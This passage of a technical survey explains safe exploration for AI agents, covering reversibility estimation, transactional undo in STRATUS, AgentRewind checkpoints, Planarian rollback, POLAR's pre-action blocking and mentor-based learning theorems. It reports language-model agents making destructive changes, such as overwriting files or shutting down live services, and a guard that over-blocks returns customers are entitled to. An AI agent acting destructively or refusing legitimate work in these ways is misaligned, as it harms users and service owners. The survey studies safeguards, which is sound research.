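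Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimate reversibility without training a reset policy. They train a neural network to predict which of two events from a recorded run came first. A whole glass always comes before its fragments, so the order is easy to predict and the change is probably irreversible. A door can go from open to closed or from closed to open, so the network can do no better than chance. A predicted probability near 1 therefore suggests an irreversible change, and one near 0.5 suggests a reversible change.

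The method needs no labels, but the records have to contain the accidents it is meant to prevent. It can also classify a reversible action as irreversible if the records never show the robot reversing it. For example, if a robot has always driven from the charger to the shelf and somebody has always carried it back, the network is trained only on trips from charger to shelf, even if the robot could drive back itself.

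*Learning to Undo* (2025) also criticises the method for applying a single threshold to every action in every state, and for comparing only events within a fixed window of time. The network can therefore miss a way back that takes longer than the window. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), other researchers use a similar classifier after the system has acted, to check whether its current state looks irreversible.

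### Repairing a cloud service in transactions

In software, a system can often save the state before it acts. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses this to let language models repair cloud services without a human. Even a good engineer can't be sure that a repair will work on such a service, and a language model may also make up commands or names. Chen and colleagues call the risk of making things worse a main barrier to giving such models control of live systems.

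STRATUS divides the work among four agents. One detects the failure, one diagnoses it, one carries out the repair and one undoes it if necessary. The first two can only read. To judge a repair, the system needs a measure of how bad the service's state is, which Chen and colleagues call its severity:

$$\mu(s)=w_1|A|+w_2|V|+w_3|L|.$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of active alerts, $|V|$ is the number of broken promises to customers, such as a maximum response time, and $|L|$ is the number of machines out of order. The designer chooses the weights. If the whole service is down, the severity is infinite.

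A repair runs as a transaction, a series of commands that the system either keeps as a whole or cancels as a whole:

1. The system records the current state, $s_{\text{pre}}$, as a checkpoint.
2. The repair agent executes its commands one after another, which leads to a state $s_{\text{post}}$.
3. If the service has not crashed and $\mu(s_{\text{post}})\le\mu(s_{\text{pre}})$, the system commits, meaning that it keeps the changes. Otherwise it aborts, and the undo agent restores the checkpoint.

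The rule assumes that only one agent at a time may change the service, that the undo restores the checkpoint exactly, and that a transaction contains at most $K$ commands. Chen and colleagues set $K$ to 20 after testing different limits with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. The success rate rose from zero with a limit of 3 steps to about 54 per cent with 10, and hardly improved beyond 15.

In one of their examples, a service starts at a severity of 15. The repair agent shuts down the running copies of a program, switches to a new image (the packaged program from which the platform starts copies) and starts three copies. The image is faulty, and severity rises to 24 and then to 30. Because this is above the starting level, the system aborts the transaction, and severity returns to 15.

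A rule that stopped as soon as severity rose would also have prevented some good repairs. In another example, severity rises from 15 to 22 during an upgrade, then falls to 11. STRATUS commits the upgrade because it compares only the final severity with the initial one.

### What no-regression covers

Chen and colleagues call their guarantee Transactional No-Regression. If $b$ is the severity when the system first detects the failure, then $\mu(s)\le b$ in every state $s$ between transactions. The proof is by induction. The first state has severity $b$. If the current state has severity at most $b$, so does the next, because reading doesn't change the state, a committed transaction leads to one that is no worse, and an aborted transaction restores the state it started from. The guarantee therefore holds however many repairs the system attempts.

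The induction shows why the first two assumptions matter. If a second program changed the service during a transaction, the undo could erase that program's changes. If the undo did not fully restore the checkpoint, each failed attempt could leave the service slightly worse, and nothing would stop the damage from adding up.

No-regression allows severity to rise during a trial, and in the example with the faulty image it doubled from 15 to 30 before the undo. Chen and colleagues call the states between transactions "externally visible", but they mean visible to the other agents. Customers can also see the states within a transaction, for example when an order fails while severity is 30. The limit $K$ bounds the number of commands in a transaction, but not how far severity can rise or how long it stays high. Even a single command can shut down a program that thousands of people are using.

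The guarantee also holds only if undo works after a crash. A crashed service has infinite severity, so the rule always aborts. But the formal definition of the undo operator covers only states in which the service hasn't crashed, so the effect of undo after a crash is undefined. If the crash also took down the interface through which the undo agent issues commands, the agent couldn't restore anything.

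If all the weights are 1, a repair that clears three alerts but puts two machines out of order lowers severity by 1, so the system commits it. Severity includes only what somebody monitors, so a repair that silently stops the nightly backups leaves it unchanged and also passes. The proof also assumes that only the agents' commands change the service, so it doesn't cover a disk that fails while the agents are reading logs.

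To make undo as faithful as possible, STRATUS saves the state of the affected resources on a stack for each change. The undo agent then reverses the changes from latest to first. This method suits Kubernetes, a widely used platform for running cloud services, because Kubernetes continually adjusts the running programs to match a written description, so the undo agent can often just restore the old description.

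Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo is still difficult in practice, especially for data inside applications and for interactions with the outside world. For example, restoring the description of a shop's database doesn't bring back the orders customers couldn't place.

### Does undo help the repairs?

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab and 18 from ITBench, two benchmarks that inject faults into emulated cloud services. They also tested a version that could retry but not undo, so each new attempt started from whatever the last one had left behind, and a version that was allowed only one attempt. All three versions used GPT-4o.

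| Version | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |

The best other agents solved 46.2 per cent of the AIOpsLab problems and 9.2 per cent of the ITBench problems.

On AIOpsLab, retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, and adding undo solved another six. That is a large effect, though it was measured on only 13 problems. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs tend to accumulate and make the service harder to recover. The retries took time, and STRATUS averaged about 14 minutes per problem, while the benchmark's own agent averaged under 4.

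On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate. In eight of the problems, restarting the affected programs one by one was enough, because this cleared the faults the benchmark had injected. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not work in real systems, where a wrong setting or a broken disk would remain.

The results show that undo can make a repair system more effective. They provide much less evidence about safety, because Chen and colleagues measured success, time, steps and cost, but not how bad the services became during failed attempts.

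### Going back to an earlier point

STRATUS restores the state at the start of the failed transaction. A coding agent that works for hours may need to go back further, or only part of the way. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint each time the language model makes a decision. The checkpoint contains the files in the agent's workspace and the model's context (the text of instructions, earlier actions and results that it works from). When the model judges that it is stuck, it picks a checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores both the files and the context to that point and adds the note.

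They compared four strategies on 82 long engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had failed.

- Continue: the agent keeps working from the current state.
- Restart: the agent starts again from the original files, with a record of its earlier failures.
- Safety Review: the agent continues, but a second, small language model checks each action and blocks those it considers unsafe.
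- AgentRewind: the agent may return to any checkpoint.

The table gives the share of tasks completed with two language models.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Safety Review | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task shows why it helps to choose how far back an agent goes. The agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and list a set of files, six of which were damaged on purpose and had to stay that way. Because of a wrong setting, the listing program "repaired" the six files by overwriting them. An agent that carried on from there couldn't recreate the originals. An agent that restarted the task recovered them but lost its finished library repairs, and it failed in all 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before the listing, kept its library repairs and completed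 the task with the right setting.

Restoring the files mattered most. When Zhuang and colleagues restored only the context, success with GPT-5.4 fell from 87.8 to 43.9 per cent, lower than with no rewinding. A plausible reason is that the restored context no longer matched the files.

The tasks are scored only on completion, so a strategy gets no credit for the harm it prevents. Safety Review's poor result is therefore weak evidence that undoing mistakes works better than predicting them. In one case that Zhuang and colleagues show, the reviewer sensibly blocked a change to a reference file that the agent had been told to leave alone.

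AgentRewind also has no permission rule like STRATUS's. It doesn't compare the states before and after a trial, and it restores a checkpoint only if the model requests it, so any damage the model doesn't detect remains. It restores only files in the workspace, so it can't take back network requests or calls to other services. Within the workspace, it doesn't restore the internal records of the version-control program Git, although Zhuang and colleagues describe rewriting Git history as a routine operation that Git's own tools can't undo.

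### Reversing changes on other people's machines

If an agent corrects records in a remote database and writes a report about it, restoring only the agent's own files removes the report and leaves the corrections. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, try to restore both together. Their system, Planarian, offers three operations:

- Snapshot records the files and running programs in the agent's sandbox (an isolated area in which its commands run), and marks the current position in a log of requests to remote services.
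- Rollback returns both the sandbox and the remote services to an earlier snapshot.
- Fork creates a second sandbox from a snapshot, so the agent can try two plans side by side.

Planarian can't copy a service that belongs to somebody else, so it reverses each request with a compensating action. Before the agent changes a row in a database, Planarian saves the old values. If the agent adds a row, Planarian records which one. A rollback goes through the log from the latest request to the earliest, restoring the old values and deleting the added rows. If Planarian can't compensate for a request, it blocks the request before it reaches the service.

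A snapshot of the sandbox can reverse a command that nobody has seen before, but somebody has to write a compensating action for each type of remote request, and the prototype covers only database commands. A forked sandbox can't use a remote service unless the service can create separate branches of its data, because the two plans would otherwise interfere with each other.

Guo and colleagues also assume that no other person or program reads or changes the same data in the meantime. If an accounting program has already sent an invoice based on a wrong price, restoring the price doesn't recall the invoice.

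In the video game Mario, an agent that used Planarian to roll back after a failure scored 15 times as much as one without it, and in two other games it scored 1.4 times as much. Rollback doesn't explain the whole gain, because an agent that took snapshots but never rolled back also did better than one that did neither. Guo and colleagues suspect that pausing for snapshots changes the game's timing. The method's low overhead is a more useful result. In tests that replayed recorded work on servers and databases, frequent snapshots and a rollback added only 1 to 3 per cent to the total time, so a system can save its state before almost every trial with little delay.

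### Grading an action before it runs

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, check for a way back before the action. Their system, POLAR, guards language models that serve customers through software tools, for instance by changing flight bookings. A designer first describes how each tool's effects could be reversed. POLAR then searches these descriptions for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action and gives each step a score $\phi$ between 0 and 1:

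| Way back | Score of the step |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the effect | $w$ |
| The effect is reversible under a condition | $w$ if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it at a loss | $w(1-w_{\text{loss}})$ |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The effect reaches the outside world | 0 |

The weight $w$ reflects the designer's confidence in the description, and $w_{\text{loss}}$ the size of the loss, such as a cancellation fee. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step,

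$$\phi(\pi)=\min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u),$$

and POLAR blocks the action if this is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. If $w$ is 0.95 and the loss 0.1, the step scores 0.855 and passes. With a loss of 0.2 it scores 0.76, and POLAR blocks the action. One step with a score of 0 is enough to block a sequence that is otherwise perfectly reversible.

POLAR doesn't test the undo sequence by running it, and it doesn't simulate the state after the action. Kang and colleagues call the sequence a hypothesis and say it doesn't prove recovery will succeed. If the designer wrongly described a non-refundable ticket as refundable, POLAR would allow the purchase.

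They tested POLAR with six language models in three simulated customer-service settings. The average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations. For airline bookings it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 with four of the six models, all weaker ones. In retail it mostly fell, and with one of the stronger models it dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods because they affect the outside world, although customers may be entitled to request them.

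The airline gain may have little to do with reversibility. In another test, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact reversals by another tool. The airline descriptions contained none, so POLAR blocked nearly every action that would change a booking. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full method. A weak model that often makes wrong changes can apparently gain just as much by making almost none. Kang and colleagues also point out that task reward doesn't measure how much harm the blocks prevented.

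### Effects that leave the system

A system can undo only its effects on things it controls. If an agent sends a message to the wrong customer, it can send a correction, but it can't make the customer forget the first message. A refund returns the money but may not cover the bank's fee or make up for rent the customer couldn't pay in the meantime. Disclosing data is the hardest action to undo, because deleting the agent's copy doesn't delete the copies others have made.

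Reading can also be irreversible. STRATUS lets its detection and diagnosis agents read freely because reading doesn't change the service. That is reasonable for server logs, but if an agent reads a medical record and passes it on, a rollback can't undo the disclosure, even though no measured quantity has changed.

Developers of undo-based systems reply that a system should refuse such actions or replace them with recoverable ones. STRATUS moves a file to a backup volume when an agent asks to delete it, and blocks the deletion of Kubernetes namespaces, which are groups of resources. Planarian rejects requests it can't compensate, and POLAR gives outside effects a score of 0. An email program could likewise keep a message as a draft until somebody approves it.

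Replacing an irreversible action with a reversible one works well when both do the same job. Moving a file frees its old location just as deleting it would, and the only drawback is that the file still takes up storage. But an agent that saves a message as a draft instead of sending it doesn't learn how the customer would have answered. If a capability involves affecting people or services outside the system, the agent can't learn it from trials that stay inside.

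Refusal works only if the system recognises the action in advance. Chen and colleagues admit that their rules may not catch every destructive command, and an exploring system might try commands whose effects outside the sandbox are unknown. The safest approach is to block every route out of the sandbox except those that somebody has checked. The system then doesn't need to predict what a command will do inside the sandbox, but somebody still has to understand what can leave it.

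Some tasks also require irreversible steps. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) uses a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which an agent pushes boxes out of the way to collect coins. Each coin disappears when the agent takes it, so an agent that refused every irreversible action could never finish. In another puzzle, the agent can push a box back to its original position but ends up on the other side of the box, so this harmless move fails an exact test of reversibility. The designer has to specify which changes matter, as with STRATUS's severity measure.

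Kang and colleagues built a version of POLAR that prompts the user for a yes or no before taking an action that is irreversible but may be legitimate. They withheld its results because their records conflicted.

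## Learning from records and mentors instead of from trials

If a system can't prove an action safe, interrupt it in time or undo it, it may still be able to learn about the action from others. A trainee surgeon learns what happens when an artery is cut by reading case notes, watching operations and asking a senior colleague. Some researchers argue that machines should learn the same way wherever mistakes are permanent, partly because of two theorems about what happens to agents that explore without enough help.

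### Curiosity without limits

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study an agent that must learn to act optimally wherever it finds itself. Its environment may be anything that a computer could simulate, including a world with traps, and it never restarts. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The value $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the average future reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, with less weight on the distant future. $V^*_\nu$ is the highest value that any policy could achieve from that point. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

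$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

Past mistakes do not count against the agent under this condition, because both values are calculated from its current state. An agent trapped in a pit satisfies the condition, since no policy could do better from there.

The theorem assumes that the true environment has no heaven, meaning that the agent's value never approaches 1. Under that assumption, any event you can name will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than a negligible probability. Cohen and colleagues apply this to the agent's own destruction. If that becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated, because a capable machine in the real world nearly always has some way to destroy itself. An autopilot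 that can't crash the plane, for example, probably has no control over the plane.

The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything over and over. Suppose a machine has pressed a red button three times without any benefit and decides never to press it again. A second world could behave exactly like the real one until the fourth press, then give the maximum reward forever. Everything the machine has seen fits both worlds, and it must become optimal in both. In the second world, pressing the button is worth 1, and the machine falls short of that by a fixed amount each time it declines. It therefore has to press the button a fourth time, then a fifth by the same argument, and so on without end.

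The argument also covers longer sequences of actions in any situation that keeps recurring. If one of these sequences destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the chance of surviving $N$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 per cent, this bound is about 0.004 per cent after 1,000 attempts.

A similar theorem holds for agents that only have to become optimal on average over time. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing a great deal.

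The result depends on requiring optimality in *every* computable environment. It does not apply to SafeMDP, because SafeMDP's Lipschitz constant rules out most of these environments in advance and its goal is limited to what it can certify from its safe seed. An agent can also avoid the result by weighing how likely each environment is. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. The unfamiliar one gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that the date never comes.

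With a discount factor of 0.9, pulling the unfamiliar lever once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so the lever is worth trying. If a pull at step 100 still gives no reward, the probability that the lever will never give one is 102/103. A plan with another pull is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops exploring. It may never find a better lever, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given what continued exploration leads to.

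### Asking a mentor now and then

A mentor can show the agent a safe action without a trial, but a mentor's time is limited. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, examine whether an agent can stay safe while it asks less and less often. At each of $T$ steps, the agent sees its situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, so the chance of surviving the whole run is the product of the payoffs. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own:

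$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life one sees only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was.

To use the mentor's answers in new situations, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If the mentor has shown an action in situation $x'$, taking it in situation $x$ is at most slightly worse than what the mentor would do there:

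$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Even with this help, the worst-case expected regret tends to 1 as $T$ grows if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$. In that limit, the agent almost certainly won't survive, although the mentor would certainly survive. This holds even if the agent knows $L$ and all the situations in advance.

The proof constructs a world in which situations are points between 0 and 1, divided into sections of equal width. In each section, a coin toss determines which of two actions is right. The wrong action is most dangerous in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges. The danger therefore changes gradually, as local generalisation requires, but the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the next.

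Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, the agent may ask 1,000 questions, and $L$ is 1. The agent never gets an answer in at least 9,000 sections and can only guess there, so it acts wrongly in about 450,000 steps. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 0.0025 per cent, but together they reduce the chance of survival to about one in 77,000.

The number of sections has to be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With a million sections, each wrong action would do so little harm that an agent that was wrong every time would still have at least a 60 per cent chance of surviving.

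In this world, the mentor's policy may switch back and forth thousands of times, so no agent could learn it from a few answers. Safe learning therefore also requires limiting either which actions the system uses or how complicated the mentor's policy can be.

### Actions that have always worked

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, let the system take an action only in circumstances that its records support. They consider cases where even one failed action is unacceptable, such as tiny robots that deliver a drug inside a patient's body. The system learns only from records of successful runs, which list the facts before and after every action. It uses these records to build an action model, a description of when each action can be executed and what it changes.

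The true preconditions are unknown, but they must have held every time the action succeeded. The learned model therefore requires every fact that held each time, and it lists as effects only the changes that somebody has recorded. With $s$ for the facts before action $a$ and $s'$ for the facts after it,

$$\widehat{\text{pre}}(a)=\bigcap_{\langle s,a,s'\rangle}s,\qquad \widehat{\text{eff}}(a)=\bigcup_{\langle s,a,s'\rangle}(s'\setminus s).$$

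Suppose a robot has two records of raising its arm:

| Record | Power | Position | Tray | Arm before | Arm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | docked | full | down | up |
| 2 | on | docked | empty | down | up |

The tray was full once and empty once, so its contents can't matter. The power was on, the robot was docked and the arm was down both times, so the model requires all three. The robot will raise its arm only when it is docked, even if docking is irrelevant. If an operator raises the arm once away from the dock and adds the record, the model drops the docking condition. The robot can't run this test itself, because its model rules out the movement.

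The model's predictions are also correct, even when an action has effects that no record shows. Suppose raising the arm also switches on a warning light, but the light was already on in both records. The model doesn't list the light as an effect, but it does treat "light on" as a precondition because the light was on each time. The robot therefore raises its arm only when the light is already on, so the model correctly predicts that the light won't change.

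Stern and Juba pass the model to an ordinary planning program and prove that any plan it finds will work. The model is safe from the first record. More records only make it more useful, because they remove unnecessary preconditions and add actions. To find a plan for all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of solvable tasks, with confidence $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m\ge\frac{(2\ln d)\,|A|}{\varepsilon}\left(|X|+\log_2\frac{2|A|}{\delta}\right)$$

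records, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $|X|$ is the number of variables that describe the state, and $d$ is the largest number of values that a variable can take. With 20 actions, 30 yes-or-no variables, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, this comes to about 22,000 records. That is a lot for a single robot but modest for a fleet, and tiny compared with the billion or so possible states.

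The bound grows slowly because a needless precondition stays in the model only until a record contradicts it. A precondition that would often block new tasks would also often conflict with the records, so it is unlikely to last. This reasoning requires new tasks to resemble the recorded ones. If all the records come from docked robots, the bound gives no assurance about tasks away from the dock. The model also leaves out any action that nobody has recorded.

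The method also assumes that the records contain every relevant fact and that an action always has the same result in the same state. Suppose nobody stood within reach of the arm in any recorded run, but the records don't mention people. The rule covers only regularities in the recorded facts, so the learned model has no precondition about people, and the robot will raise its arm beside a visitor.

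### Effects that depend on a combination

*Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to actions whose effects depend on the circumstances. The paper's example is a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction only in patients with a rare blood type. If every recorded patient had a common blood type, Stern and Juba's rule still works, because it makes a common blood type a precondition for giving the medicine.

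A reaction that requires two causes is harder to prevent. Suppose it occurs only in patients who have the rare blood type and also take a second drug. The records may include a patient with the rare blood type who took only the medicine and a patient with a common blood type who took both drugs, neither of whom had a reaction. Because neither a common blood type nor the absence of the second drug held for both patients, the rule drops both conditions. It then allows the medicine for a patient with the rare blood type who takes the second drug.

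A safe learner therefore has to consider combinations of facts, and 30 yes-or-no facts can be combined in about 200 trillion ways. Mordoch and colleagues prove that the number of records needed to learn a useful safe model may grow exponentially. To avoid this, they have the designer limit how many facts can jointly trigger an effect. A limit of two leaves about 1,800 combinations. They also assume that each result of an action has at most one trigger.

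Their algorithm, Conditional-SAM, begins by treating every permitted combination as a possible trigger for every result. It deletes a combination if a record shows that the combination held but the result didn't appear, or that the result appeared when the combination didn't hold. The system may then act if none of the remaining combinations holds, so the result can't appear. It may also act if the result is already true, or if past runs have shown the result and all its remaining possible triggers hold, so it is certain to appear. In the example, nobody has recorded a reaction and the dangerous pair is still on the list, so the system withholds the medicine. On standard planning problems, the learned models could solve most test tasks in most domains.

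In this work, "safe" means only that a plan will run and lead to the states the model predicts. Those states may still be harmful. Mordoch and colleagues argue that correct predictions let a planner enforce safety limits in the usual sense, because anything the planner rules out won't happen when the plan runs.

Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, also learn from failed runs. They keep a pessimistic model like Stern and Juba's and an optimistic one that requires only what the failures prove necessary. If even the optimistic model yields no plan, the task is impossible.

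Suppose someone tried to raise the robot's arm while the robot was docked, the arm was down and the power was off, and the arm didn't move. Power was the only condition on the pessimistic list that wasn't met, so it must be a true precondition. The optimistic model now requires power too, but it still allows the robot to raise its arm when undocked, and the pessimistic model doesn't. With enough examples, the two models converge on the true one.

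### Finding out by query

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) presents a method for learning what an existing system can do. Each query has the system follow a given policy from a given starting state. The method chooses queries for which candidate models of the system predict different results, so the outcome shows which model to discard. The finished model describes each capability by the conditions it requires and its possible effects, with their probabilities.

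Making queries can take far less data than waiting for a suitable record, but the most informative query may also be the most dangerous. The robot's most informative query would be to raise the arm away from the dock. If the dock is what keeps the robot from tipping over, this query would tip it over.

A simulator can run the query without damage, but its answer is right only if its builders modelled the robot's balance correctly. A test rig with a safety harness gives a more reliable answer about balance, but it costs more and covers only the accidents its designers expected. Capability assessment is therefore best done before deployment. Afterwards, the system can run a query by itself only if the query satisfies another permission rule, for instance because every possible result is harmless or reversible. Otherwise, the system can ask a person.

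### Letting a mentor do the exploring

Cohen and colleagues take this approach with an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. From time to time, Mentee hands control to the mentor and watches. Otherwise, it takes the actions with the highest expected reward according to its current beliefs.

How often it does this depends on how much it expects to learn. Mentee starts with a probability for each possible environment and for each policy the mentor might have. The expected information gain $G_{m,k}$ measures how much $m$ steps under the mentor, starting $k$ steps ago, would be expected to change these probabilities. The chance of handing over at a given step is

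$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\;\sum_{0\le k<m}\min\Big(1,\;\frac{\eta\,G_{m,k}}{m}\Big),$$

where $\eta$ sets how eager Mentee is to learn. The sum over $m$ covers short and long lessons. The sum over $k$ includes lessons that would already be under way, which gives long ones a chance to run to the end.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of Mentee handing over to its mentor tends to zero and that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. Mentee can gain only a finite amount of information, because its initial uncertainty is finite. If the chance of handing over kept returning to some fixed level above zero, Mentee would gain an infinite amount. Once it has little left to learn from the mentor, it can correctly predict how much reward the mentor's policy would earn, and it would change its own plan if that plan earned less.

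Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid with hidden reward dispensers and traps. Each dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and an agent that entered a trap lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps.

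This test is small and uses an ideal mentor. The exact form of Mentee cannot run on a real computer because it considers every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues also point out that only Mentee's exploration is safe. When it acts on its own beliefs, it may still enter dangerous situations because it has generalised badly from what it has seen.

### Becoming self-sufficient

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give a stronger guarantee for an agent that never restarts and may never see the same state twice. They compare two runs from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the agent:

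$$\text{Regret}=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t))-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $s^m_t$ is the mentor's state at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the agent's. If the agent falls into a pit at the first step, its regret includes all the reward the mentor later receives. Under asymptotic optimality, by contrast, the agent would still count as a success in the pit.

The algorithm adapts an ordinary learning method that predicts the mentor's next action and normally receives the right answer every time. The adapted version asks the mentor at random, with a fixed, small probability, and learns only from those answers. Before each action, the agent also looks through the stored states in which the mentor took the predicted action and finds the one most similar to its current state. If the distance between the two states is greater than a threshold $\varepsilon$, the agent asks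 the mentor and does what the mentor does. Otherwise, it follows the prediction.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall and the threshold is half a metre. It is 12 m away and predicts that the mentor would keep going, but the closest it has seen the mentor keep going is 15 m, so it asks. If it had seen the mentor keep going at 11.8 m, it would continue without asking. The prediction might still be wrong, but because of the check, local generalisation limits the extra risk of each such mistake to $L\varepsilon$. The random questions also keep mistakes rare, so the total extra risk over the run tends to zero as $T$ grows.

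The last part of the proof derives a reward guarantee from the safety guarantee, without changing the algorithm. The agent never observes the payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. This includes functions that describe the probability of moving into good states. An agent that does nearly as well as the mentor on all of these must end up in states nearly as good as the mentor's. Its regret in reward is at most $T+1$ times the bound on the extra risk.

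If $n$ is the number of dimensions of the state, then both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

apart from constants and a logarithm. Both therefore shrink towards zero per step, so the agent becomes self-sufficient. How quickly this happens depends heavily on $n$. The table shows the share of steps with a question if the number of questions follows this expression exactly.

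| Dimensions | Share of the first million steps | Steps needed to reach 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 32% | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

At ten decisions a second, $10^8$ steps take about four months and $10^{12}$ take over 3,000 years. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when $n$ is large, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The agent has to ask questions across the whole state space because it has no other way to learn. An initial set of records could replace many of these questions, but the researchers leave that to future work.

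### What the mentor has to provide

The mentor has to be available throughout the run and answer before the agent acts. A person can't do this ten times a second, so a fast machine would need a trusted program as its mentor, or a way to stop and wait, which not every machine has. Copying even one action can leave the agent dependent on the mentor. For example, a skilled driver may take a bend fast because she can control the skid. An agent that copies her will find the skid unfamiliar and ask her what to do, and she will have only a fraction of a second to reply.

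The mentor also has to be safe, since the theorem compares the agent only with the mentor. If the mentor would crash in one run out of ten, the agent may do so too. Plaut and colleagues (2024) suggest that if no almost-always-safe mentor is available, perhaps it is better not to use the system at all.

The mentor's policy must be consistent and belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. This excludes the endlessly switching policy used in the impossibility proof. One such class is "brake if the wall is closer than some fixed distance", where the agent has to learn the distance. Even for this class, the theorem requires some randomness in where the agent ends up. Otherwise, each new state could fall between the distances at which the mentor is known to brake and those at which the mentor is known to keep going, and the agent could keep making mistakes. A person who is tired, or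 who brakes differently from one day to the next, doesn't have a fixed policy for the agent to learn.

Similar states must also call for similar actions. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, an agent that compared only sizes would wrongly treat them as alike. The agent needs an exact measure of how far its current state is from those it has asked about, though it doesn't need a full description of what makes two states similar. Plaut and colleagues compare having such a measure to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly, which remains an open problem.

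If a mentor can recognise dangerous actions when the agent proposes them, Cohen and colleagues consider it better for the mentor to block those actions and otherwise let the agent act freely than to give demonstrations. But they believe that in complex environments a mentor may avoid dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise them as dangerous. Demonstrations still work in that case, because the mentor only has to act as usual.

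A mentor who always acts as usual also limits what the agent can learn. The 2025 theorem guarantees performance close to the mentor's, but the agent learns only from the mentor's answers, so it cannot discover a better policy through its own rewards. Mentee can surpass its mentor, but without a guarantee of safety. Plaut and colleagues also describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent eventually earns nearly the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result holds only for a finite number of states and hypotheses about the world. If nobody has ever used a robot's new gripper, somebody has to try it before the mentor has anything to demonstrate.

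## Do the guarantees hold when a generative model proposes the actions?

A robot trying out a new gripper without a mentor needs a way to choose its first movement, and random search works poorly. Suppose picking up a cup takes 20 movements in a row and only one option in ten works at each step. A robot choosing at random would succeed, on average, once in $10^{20}$ attempts. Generative models narrow the search by learning from large collections of examples and producing new ones, such as a whole arm movement, a plan or a working program.

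Many of the proofs in the earlier sections don't depend on how the system's proposer, the part that suggests actions, makes its choices. Those proofs still hold when the proposer is a generative model, even though such a model is hard to trust because nobody can tell from its parameters what it will suggest next. The Generalized Action Governor, for example, checks every action, so its proof holds even if a language model proposes them.

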